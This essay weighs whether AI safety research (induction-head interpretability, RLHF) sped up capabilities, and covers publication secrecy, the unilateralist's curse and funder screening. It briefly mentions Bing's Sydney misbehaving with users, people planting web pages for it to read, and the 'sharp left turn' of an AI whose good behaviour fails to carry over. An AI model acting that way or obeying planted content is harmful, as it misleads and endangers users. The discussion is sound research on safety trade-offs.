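Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. They look for the parts that produce a behaviour, then change or remove those parts to test their explanation. RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In practice, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

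People worried about AI risk worked on interpretability and RLHF before anyone knew how capabilities researchers would use them. Some of those uses are now known, so we can check which ones the screening questions would have identified.

### What induction heads do

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its predictions usually improve as it gets further into a document. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lets a user teach a model a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt.

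*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one simple mechanism, the induction head, might account for most in-context learning. A transformer contains many attention heads, which pick out relevant earlier tokens and bring information forward from them. An induction head uses this to complete a pattern that has already appeared. Suppose a story mentions "Inspector Varga" and the word "Inspector" comes up again a page later. A head in an earlier layer has labelled each token with the one before it, so "Varga" is labelled "Inspector". The induction head finds the token with that label and makes the model more likely to predict "Varga" next. This works even for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training.

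"In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a paper from Anthropic, reports on 34 models and more than 50,000 tests in which researchers switched off individual attention heads. In small models, in-context learning fell sharply without the induction heads. For large models, the researchers had mainly a correlation, with the heads forming early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

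"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argued for the safety value of interpretability on the grounds that people who understand a model's internal structures may be able to fix its problems more systematically and anticipate new ones. It also pointed out that a model that learns while reading is harder to predict after a long text, and that dangerous behaviour might appear as abruptly as induction heads did during training.

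### From induction heads to H3

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by carrying a running summary, or state. For each new input *u*, it updates the state *x* and produces an output *y*:

*x*ᵢ = A*x*ᵢ₋₁ + B*u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = C*x*ᵢ + D*u*ᵢ

Training sets the four matrices A, B, C and D. For a text of *N* tokens, computation grows roughly as *N* log *N* instead of *N*². At 65,536 tokens, *N*² is 4,096 times *N* log₂ *N*, but the actual speedup is much smaller because the individual steps take different amounts of time.

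In 2022 these models were still worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the induction head task, a special symbol appears among random letters and again at the end, and the model has to repeat the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then one of the letters again, and has to give the matching number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including for H3, the design that came out of this work.

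| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The researchers concluded that two older state space models, Gated State Spaces and S4D, could not recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens that are far apart. They designed H3 to do both. Suppose a text contains "a 3" and later another "a". One part of H3 keeps the last few tokens, so when the 3 arrives, H3 still has the "a" before it. A multiplication then stores the 3 in a longer memory only because it followed an "a". When "a" appears again, a second multiplication retrieves the 3.

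An induction head does much the same thing, but that doesn't prove the researchers copied it, because anything that solves these tasks has to link a token to the one before it and find the match later. Fu and colleagues wrote that linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention, had loosely inspired the layer.

They took the induction head task from the Anthropic paper and, probably more importantly, the claim that abilities of this kind explain most in-context learning. That claim gave them a reason to expect that success on a toy task would carry over to real language. It was unproven for large models, but this didn't matter much to them because they could train a language model and see whether the success carried over.

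The H3 researchers probably didn't need the induction head task to find the weakness in Gated State Spaces. According to *Zoology* (2023), a later study of recall in language models, researchers had been testing network designs on an older task, associative recall, since 2014. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that shares several authors with the H3 paper, also described H3 as a response to the failures of Gated State Spaces on associative recall. That task would have shown the same weakness less starkly, since Gated State Spaces scored 78% on it and 6.8% on the induction head task.

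The results on real text give another reason for doubt. Fu and colleagues measured the perplexity of models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | On its own | With two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
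| Transformer | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 alone improved on Gated State Spaces by 3 points. But once both had two attention layers, the difference was only 0.2, and both beat the transformer. Someone who had never heard of induction heads could therefore have added two attention layers to the older design and got nearly the same result. Fu and colleagues then scaled the mixed version of H3 up to 2.7 billion parameters. To do that, they relied on a faster way of running the layers on graphics chips, which had no obvious connection to interpretability.

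### Hyena and "mechanistic design"

Hyena, the next design in the chain, alternates two operations that need little compute. One mixes information across the whole text, and the other multiplies the result by a signal computed from the text. H3 is roughly equivalent to Hyena with two rounds of these operations, and Gated State Spaces to Hyena with one. Most of Hyena's layer therefore came from earlier state space models, by way of H3.

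Poli and colleagues took their tests from interpretability, describing the tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability." They made the tasks harder by using larger vocabularies and sequences of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and used the results to identify which properties of attention a replacement should keep. They also cited the induction heads paper as evidence that models use only a small part of attention's power on language, which gave them a reason to look for a replacement. These tests seem to have been more useful for Hyena than for H3, though the researchers could have made associative recall harder in the same way.

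A 335-million-parameter Hyena model needed 20% less computation to match a transformer. If that saving had held for the largest models, it would have equaled about five weeks of growth in computation at the tenfold yearly rate that Anthropic's founders noticed in the 2010s. But Poli and colleagues tested only language models with fewer than a billion parameters. Hyena's speed advantage grew with the length of the text. It was twice as fast as a highly optimized version of attention at about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

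By the end of 2023 this way of working had a name, "mechanistic design", which *Zoology* describes as using explanations of how networks work to design new architectures and learning algorithms. The influence of a general method like this is harder to trace than that of a single test, and it may affect more designs. It is also harder to say what would have happened without the induction heads paper, because people had already been using artificial tasks to check new designs for years.

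### Whether to publish interpretability research

Alarm on Twitter about H3 led the alignment researchers Hobbhahn and Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They concluded that there was no general answer, and recommended showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They called this "differential publishing", a term Apollo Research also adopted that year.

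They had found very few capability gains that depended on interpretability, and thought most progress had come from high-level ideas and trial and error. But this didn't reassure them much, because they expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities at about the same rate as it became useful for alignment. The small number of gains so far might only mean that the field wasn't yet good at explaining networks.

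A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if a few findings cause most of the harm. Suppose one finding in a hundred leads to a large capability advance. A group that publishes twenty findings then has an 82% chance of seeing no large advance from them, and it may wrongly conclude that its next finding is safe.

The post collected opinions from other researchers. One of them, Lucius, thought that alignment required understanding a network well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood networks that well could probably improve them enormously. In the comments, he compared the field to nuclear physics, where the same knowledge led to both reactors and bombs. A commenter who favoured publishing replied that people who aren't trying to get more out of training rarely do so by accident, because doing so is hard and many others are already trying.

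Two commenters nearly settled part of this question with a bet. One thought that good engineers would recommend articles by Chris Olah, a co-author of the induction heads paper, to anyone who wanted to get better at building models. The other offered even odds that none of the articles would make the top ten in a survey, but the first wanted two to one.

Nanda, who had also worked on the induction heads paper, cared less about publication rules than about which research people chose to do. He would ask whether a result directly helped a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. This is narrower than asking whether a capabilities team would want the result. The induction heads paper would probably have passed this test, since it mainly improved understanding. An example of a result that would fail is a trick found with interpretability tools and published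 as a faster training method.

James Payor admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought that publishing it had probably been quite harmful. Nanda answered that great work attracts researchers who then do more of it. Payor replied that the research had also attracted the people who built Hyena, and that capabilities work had more people and money. He preferred recruiting through invitation-only workshops.

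In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares supported interpretability research but expected it to lead to serious capability improvements before researchers understood AI well enough to prevent a disaster. He wanted researchers to start keeping their work private before they found those improvements. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. He also thought it was much more important to stop people publishing research that was openly about capabilities.

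A commenter called 1a3orn objected that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a few big insights, when it is also a set of tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. Five years from now, the commenter would rather have good tools for looking inside any model and capabilities six months further along than have neither. If interpretability depends on such tools, secrecy would do much more harm than Soares's post suggests.

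In another reply, a commenter argued that interpretability might become more useful to capabilities researchers. These researchers had made much of their progress by trying many small changes to a network and keeping what worked. As models get more expensive, each attempt costs more, which gives researchers more reason to look for an explanation before trying a change. The commenter knew of only two papers that had used interpretability to improve the capabilities of language models, both from one lab.

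H3 partly supports Soares's view. He was right that early findings would have only modest effects, but H3 came less than ten months after the induction heads paper, which was presented as preliminary. This fits the warning in the 80,000 Hours collection that teams usually start keeping their work private too late. Chan later argued that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much, since few ideas for new architectures still work at larger scale, though he added that one that did could matter a great deal.

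### Interpretability since 2023

Later research has supported the original finding in small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three newer models and tested them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance, so larger models may have other ways of doing the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

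The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts also claims much wider practical benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that sustained study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". His examples are attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason) and outlier values (a few unusually large numbers inside a network). He counts informal analysis as interpretability, and wants researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement.

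If Potts is right, H3 is a small part of what model builders have gained from looking inside networks. But he is describing a whole field, and much of that analysis probably came from people who were trying to improve models. Gains from their work are not capabilities externalities, because they were not a side effect of safety research. They still show that a capabilities team may want a finding about how attention works, even if it includes no method for improving models.

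Interpretability does not seem to have had the success that worried Soares. By 2025 Nanda, who then ran Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had moved away from his earlier hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. But partial understanding can still be useful in training, and companies that use it to build frontier models have commercial reasons not to disclose this, so finding few published examples would be only weak evidence that such use is rare.

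### What RLHF did for ChatGPT

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He defended RLHF as a first step towards harder methods such as debate, which also rely on expensive human judgements. He thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF was responsible for most of that. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, had made it very easy to try, and had released it when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought training on good examples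 of dialogue, without RLHF, would have had nearly the same effect.

The closest thing to a test of RLHF's effect is a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which it released within days of ChatGPT, but trained its predecessor, text-davinci-002, to imitate selected answers. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One user who had tried text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation.

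Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave several reasons to distrust the comparison. The newer model may have had different training data or benefited from other improvements. The older model also depended on human judgement, because OpenAI had trained it on the answers that reviewers rated highest, a method some people also call "RLHF". The comparison therefore mostly shows the benefit of one way of using human ratings over another, and is weak evidence of what would have happened if nobody at OpenAI had worked on learning from human ratings.

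Habryka thought a better test was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. It behaved so badly with some users that he called it "economically unviable". If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as Gwern Branwen guessed, the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a product. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, and users were planting pages for it to find.

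Most plausibly, RLHF helped more by preventing bad answers than by improving good ones, as one commenter suggested. That would explain why ordinary comparisons showed only a modest gain. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people may care more about its worst answers than its average ones. If so, Christiano could be right about the comparisons and still underestimate how much RLHF improved the product.

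### What would have happened without the safety researchers

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something as good without help from alignment researchers. Habryka was less sure. He replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued strongly that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team that had developed independently of Christiano's colleagues. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

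Christiano and Habryka also tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped up AGI by attracting investment. Christiano accepted that it might have raised AI investment by $10 billion, because Habryka was counting a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought this increase of 2% to 5% would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and speed it up perhaps three to five times as much.

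| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons for ChatGPT's success | Chat format, easy access, unnoticed progress | RLHF |
| Without RLHF | Training on good dialogues would have worked about as well | A chatbot would have been much harder to control |
| Without safety researchers | Others would have developed it when it mattered commercially | Others might not have developed it in time |
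| How much closer ChatGPT's release brought AGI | 1–4 weeks | About 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates differ by a factor of four to eight, less than the tone of their argument suggests. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so on his figures RLHF brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano later made a "wild" guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

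The work also had benefits, but Christiano acknowledged that he had expected methods like debate to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, and had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He considered this the most convincing argument against his own impact. If those methods weren't going to work for years, safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that succeeds at small scale.

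### What a reviewer could have known

The table applies the four screening questions to the induction heads paper and to RLHF at two stages. OpenAI began its RLHF research in 2017. By about 2020, the researchers had a version for language models that looked ready to use in products, and some of them had begun to apply it.

| Question | Induction heads, 2022 | RLHF, 2017 | RLHF, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
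| Would a capabilities team want it? | Perhaps, for testing new designs | Apparently not | Yes |
| Would it work on a system nobody has tried to make safe? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the safety benefit specific? | Not very | Fairly, if later methods worked | Fairly, but those methods were late |
| How many people need to know? | Other interpretability researchers | A small team | OpenAI's product staff too |

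A careful reviewer of the induction heads paper would have found some cause for concern. The paper linked induction, a simple ability, to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had already made famous, and designers of new networks had been using similar recall tasks for years. A reviewer who knew this could have predicted that designers would test new networks on induction. It would have been much harder to predict which design would result, or whether anyone would use it in a large model.

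RLHF would have looked less dangerous in 2017 than it turned out to be. At the time, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. A reviewer could reasonably have concluded that no capabilities team wanted it. The reviewer would still have seen a risk when answering the second question, since RLHF can make almost any model more useful, but the same is true of nearly everything interpretability researchers discover.

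By 2020 the first question had a clear answer, which the reviewer could have found by asking it again. Habryka says that for about two years before ChatGPT he warned people that RLHF removed obstacles to commercial use. He recalls Christiano replying that if this were true, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. This inference is risky for any group that works on neglected problems, because the group may have noticed something useful before others did.

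Keeping the induction heads paper private would probably have had little effect on capabilities research. Fu and colleagues would have lost one test and a good argument for taking that test seriously, but they would still have had associative recall and the idea of adding attention layers. Withholding the paper would also have deprived interpretability researchers of a finding they were still building on in 2025.

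Keeping the RLHF papers private might have slowed other companies, but not OpenAI. To delay ChatGPT, OpenAI's RLHF team would have had to turn the project down, do it at an organization with no product to sell, or stop before the method was ready to use in a product. Stopping early would probably have hindered safety research the least, because researchers can study many of RLHF's failures with a rough version.

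## Agreements between organizations, and conditions set by funders

A careful group controls only its own releases, so if OpenAI's RLHF team had stopped early, another group could still have finished the method. When several groups have the same dangerous idea, the least worried group decides whether it becomes public.

Suppose ten groups have found the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If they judge independently, the chance that none publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

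### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone and relies on its own estimate of whether the action would do good. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner often overpays because whoever most overestimates an object's value is likely to win it.

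In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then *p* is about 16%, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The harm arises because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, even though each agent's error is as likely to be negative as positive.

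Bostrom and colleagues give a possible example from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He guessed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may also have kept quiet, but their silence could last only until one of them changed his mind.

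### When the groups' mistakes are related

The 65% figure assumes that the groups' mistakes are unrelated. Safety researchers read the same forums and often train in the same programmes, so they may all overlook the same danger. The table keeps each group's chance of a mistake at 10% and changes only how the mistakes are related.

| How the ten groups make mistakes | At least one thinks the idea is safe | At least six think it is safe |
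|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | about 0.015% |
| In two camps of five, each always agreeing | 19% | 1% |
| All together | 10% | 10% |

When groups tend to make the same mistakes, the dangerous idea is less likely to be published, but consultation is also less useful. A majority vote would almost never approve the idea if the groups judge independently, but a group learns nothing from asking the other nine if they all think alike.

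The formula also assumes that groups learn nothing from one another's behaviour. The discussion of *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* confirms that the "naive" agents in the original model ignore what others do. A more thoughtful group would wonder why nobody else had published. Suppose it thinks an idea is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and knows another group had the idea a year ago. If that group would have published a harmless idea 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time, its silence lowers the chance that the idea is harmless from 50% to 10%.

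But groups rarely know who else has an idea. If there is only a 50% chance that the other group ever had it, the same silence lowers the figure to 37%. Secrecy makes this worse, because a group that hides its projects also hides which ideas it looked at and decided not to release.

A group can allow for the unilateralist's curse without knowing who the others are. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it imagine being the most optimistic of the agents, since its decision only makes a difference in that case, and ask whether it would still act. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act if it estimates the value of acting at anything above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation for real decisions, where nobody can reliably estimate the value of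 publishing.

Competition may raise the risk above what the formula gives. Bostrom and colleagues note that scientists win prizes for being first. A group that learns a rival has the same idea may therefore hurry to publish it.

### Voting on a secret

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people limit how often they act alone to what is good for the group. They can do this by sharing their reasoning, adjusting their own estimates, or keeping their opinions but letting the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, but it would not protect the group if that person's judgement were poor. In the paper's simulations, a majority vote did better, almost as well as knowing the true value of the action.

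Voting on whether to publish an idea is awkward because the voters have to know the idea. Groups that already have it could vote without spreading it further, but they would first have to find one another, and a group that asks around may give the idea away. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who can't hold a vote should imagine one and act only if most of the others would approve. This requires no communication, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

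It is also hard to decide who should vote. Groups that judged a line of research dangerous and dropped it early won't have the result, so a vote among the groups that have it will favour the optimists. A group might also want a vote but intend to publish whatever the outcome.

Biologists have made such agreements work for a time. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. Neither agreement was legally binding. The journals could refuse to publish a paper, but AI researchers can post theirs online without an editor's approval.

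One objection to the whole principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, but most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against it. In answer to the objection, they suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good.

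The objection is weaker for an AI capabilities insight than for a leak like Ellsberg's. He revealed information the public needed to judge its government, but a faster training method gives the public nothing similar. The objection is stronger when a group wants to publish evidence that a model is dangerous and its peers would rather it didn't.

### Matching policies

Conjecture hoped that other groups would adopt policies like its own. Researchers from two such groups could then talk more freely, without agreeing on new terms every time, because they would know what each could repeat and to whom. If the groups worked together on a secret project, each group's coordinator would know about it. Before publishing anything, the groups would ask an adjudicator they both trusted to settle the matter. These safeguards also make a leak more likely, because the coordinators and the adjudicator have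 to know the secret.

Conjecture relied mainly on reputation to enforce secrecy rules between organizations. Anyone who leaked an agreed secret would be "forever tarnished", and Conjecture thought this threat was enough in a field as small as alignment. The threat works only if people can tell who leaked. When a shared idea appears in a stranger's paper, the stranger may have heard it from someone or thought of it independently. The threat also weakens as the field grows and people can find work with employers who haven't heard about the leak.

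Matching policies alone would not solve the unilateralist's curse, because they cover what one group tells another. Two groups that made the same discovery independently would still decide separately how to handle it. Few groups had adopted such a policy when Conjecture reported on its own policy four months later.

### Keeping other people's secrets

Thane Ruthenis's 2023 proposal for researchers who hear a dangerous idea from a colleague starts from the fact that alignment researchers disagree about how AI might cause a disaster. One of their theories may be roughly right, but it probably looks wrong to nearly everyone else. If people repeat whatever seems harmless to them, they will eventually repeat something that is dangerous according to the correct theory. The alternative is to confide only in people who already agree with them, which keeps ideas from passing between camps.

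Ruthenis therefore wanted researchers to keep quiet about what others consider exfohazardous, even if they think the worry is absurd. The rule exempts people who already knew the idea or later discover it alone. Otherwise, a stranger could oblige someone never to mention birds again by announcing that birds are an exfohazard. Under this rule, hearing a secret should leave a listener no more likely to spread it than before, so the speaker risks little by confiding in them.

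One reader thought this was a terrible policy. If Alice describes her research to someone, and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, considers it dangerous, the listener apparently has to obey Bob. Some people think almost everything about AI is dangerous, so the most cautious person in the field could silence everyone.

When any one member of a group can block an action, as under Conjecture's rule that everyone must agree to a release, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic member's estimate. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

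Ruthenis replied that the rule was narrower than the reader thought. Only the person who passed on the idea can restrict it, so Bob has no say over what Alice tells people. The reader accepted this version, but thought it followed from the ordinary rule against repeating what people tell you in confidence.

The narrower rule removes most of the veto, but a very cautious researcher can still restrict what others say by being the first to tell them many ideas, including harmless ones the others would have preferred to discuss openly. Listeners could protect themselves by asking whether an idea comes with conditions before they hear it.

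It is also hard to know whether a discovery is independent. Ruthenis admitted that a secret might steer a listener towards research that leads to the same idea, and the listener might then sincerely believe they had found it themselves. Another reader suggested a time limit, so that someone who would have found the idea a week later would keep quiet for a week. Only the listener can estimate that delay, and nobody can check the estimate, so the rule depends on the listener's honesty and on how much they value being trusted again.

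### A general call for silence

Leake wanted much broader limits on sharing ideas than Ruthenis did. Leake co-founded Orthogonal, which does mathematical research on the nature of agents, and was its head of research. In a 2024 post, Leake asked alignment researchers to share ideas about AI only in private with people they trust. Leake asked those who had nowhere private to share their ideas to keep them to themselves or, if that was too hard, to stop thinking about AI.

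Leake argued that an idea already being public is no reason to publish it, because publishing can still make it better known. Leake also argued that even a small contribution to capabilities counts, and that researchers don't have to wait for others to agree before staying silent, because each person who does so reduces the danger a little.

The last claim is true, but the reduction may be very small, because the groups most likely to agree not to publish are usually those that were least likely to publish something dangerous anyway. Suppose that five of the ten groups are careful, with a 2% chance each of publishing a dangerous idea by mistake, and the other five have an 18% chance each. The chance that at least one publishes such an idea is about 66%. If the careful groups follow Leake's advice and publish nothing, it falls only to 63%.

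The post drew dozens of comments, many of them critical. One reader argued that good researchers can't do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy". Another warned that people who are afraid to discuss capabilities may become afraid to think about them. Some commenters thought that Leake overestimated the value of ideas, because capabilities researchers already have too many to try and usually ignore the ones that come without experiments. One of these critics would still have held back a cheap training trick that its inventor had tested and found to work.

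Another commenter, like Christiano, argued from the small size of the safety field. The commenter estimated that even moving every safety researcher into capabilities work would speed up that work by less than 10%, while silence might slow safety research by half. Someone replied that RLHF was evidence that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size. The commenter doubted that example but accepted that the argument would fail if such cases were common.

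In the discussion, Leake sounded more moderate, writing that the post was meant to make people weigh the effects of publishing, which too many didn't do at all. Leake also listed subjects that were mostly good to publish, including decision theory and other work on what goals to give an AI, rather than how to make it adopt them.

No forum enforced the proposal, and Leake acknowledged that researchers had no suitable place to share such work privately. Readers suggested two designs for one. The first would show trusted members the title and summary of a restricted post, but require them to declare that they were going to read the rest. The forum would record each declaration and freeze the access of anyone who opened unusually many posts. The second would have the author encrypt each post for a chosen list of readers. A reader could defeat either design by taking screenshots. Someone else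 doubted that any such community could last, because one large enough to compete with the AI companies would attract spies, and splitting it into small cells to keep them out would end the lively discussion it needed.

One commenter recalled a similar campaign in computer security. The "antisec" movement argued that people should stop publishing ways to break into software, but it failed, and its view has disappeared from mainstream debate.

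### What funders ask about

Funders can refuse to pay for work that might advance AI capabilities. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) says in *Our grantmaking process* that it tries to screen out grants that are too likely to do serious harm. It worries particularly about work that could make AI progress significantly faster, and also about work that could make dangerous AI look safe.

One manager investigates each application, writes up its benefits and drawbacks, and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. Having several people judge the same project partly remedies the unilateralist's curse. It would work better if the other managers scored the application before reading the assessment, because their mistakes would be more independent.

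The fund enforces this condition by rejecting applications, so it can't catch a proposal that seems harmless but later leads to a faster training method. It is also unclear whether the fund still follows exactly this procedure. According to ARM Fund's *Grants*, the fund launched in December 2023 with a team that had recommended AI safety grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, and planned to take a similar approach.

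The Long-Term Future Fund said in its announcement for the first quarter of 2025 that it expected a clear majority of the projects it supported to focus on reducing existential risk from AI. It named broad areas, such as research on transformative technologies and better ways to govern them. Its managers may well have considered capability risk too, since the two funds were closely connected, but applicants couldn't learn that from the list of areas.

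Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Applicants first submitted 300 words, and those who advanced provided their research plans, organizational structure, timeline and budget. The funder said it might ask how a project related to its two main concerns, keeping near-human-level AI agents safe and finding methods that would still work on superintelligence. Its description of the process includes no question about whether a project might speed up capabilities, though each area had its own eligibility criteria, which may have addressed this.

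At least one of the areas deserved such a question. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to train a model that is weak when it answers immediately but much stronger when it writes out a long chain of reasoning. This would benefit safety because people could check the reasoning. But AI companies also want models that reason better at length, and the same training method might work just as well on a model that nobody has tried to make safe.

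Applications closed in April 2025. Trainees may assess incoming proposals and draft sections of later calls, with guidance from a mentor, in a placement described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Someone who wants the funder to ask about capability risk could start with that placement.

Funders sometimes have other reasons for excluding work that might advance capabilities. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), written for a call about protecting society from AI's effects, rules out training methods that make a model's answers more factual. Such methods could also make a better product, but the call excluded them because it was about the systems surrounding AI, such as ways to build trust in genuine news. A project on those systems could qualify without anyone asking whether it would speed up AI.

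### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with other funders. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team can deliver. Applicants had to consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but this was part of the feasibility criterion and seems to mean risks to the project. None of the five criteria covers whether a result would help capabilities researchers. Each funder could also apply its own criteria at the second stage, so a cautious funder could have considered this then.

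UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set no fixed rule on publication. The institute told applicants that it would decide on restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of the money, and that they should check before releasing results. It mentioned commercial or sensitive information as a possible concern for projects backed by venture capital. That wording could equally cover a capabilities insight or an ordinary trade secret.

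The project offers venture capital to speed up "commercial alignment solutions", so some of the results are meant to become products. This may be the quickest way to get a safety method into use. RLHF also reached the public this way. The project's funders include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which could use a good method in their own models.

UK AISI has stronger means of enforcement than researchers have in any of their agreements with each other. It checks applicants' backgrounds, has them sign a funding agreement, and normally pays monthly in arrears once they have reported on agreed milestones. Most projects also have a monthly call with an expert from the institute, and all end with a report. If the funding agreement included a condition on capability risk, the institute could ask about it every month and stop paying if a team broke it. It could use something like Hendrycks and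 Mazeika's worksheet, which would take each team very little time.

That would now have to wait for another programme. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Applications are closed, and the institute is unlikely to run anything similar in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

An applicant who faces a strict condition from one funder may simply apply to another. Open Philanthropy's call listed six programmes at other organizations that applicants could try. If five funders each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, and the applicant tries all five, there is a 67% chance that at least one funds it. Funders could reduce that chance by telling one another which proposals they rejected for capability risk, although more people would then hear about the ideas in those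 proposals.

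## What secrecy has cost in mentoring, hiring, funding and credibility

When MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal, it predicted five substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would give less help to researchers elsewhere and get less feedback from them. It would have more trouble raising money, because donors would see less of its work. Keeping secrets would also bring social strain and extra administration. MIRI said these drawbacks were why it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. It planned to work hard to offset the difficulty with recruiting and wasn't very worried about giving less help to outside researchers, but thought it would probably bear the other three in full.

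Most of the evidence on the effects of secrecy comes from former staff, donors and one published conversation among members of a small MIRI team. People with complaints may be more likely to write about their experience, but confidentiality stops some of them from telling all of it.

### A team that couldn't see its mentor's ideas

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI full-time from September 2022 to March 2023, then quarter-time until September. He started with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later. Soares, their mentor, talked with them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They began with what Soares called the "sharp left turn", the possibility that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. Later they tried to understand how an idealised goal-directed mind would think.

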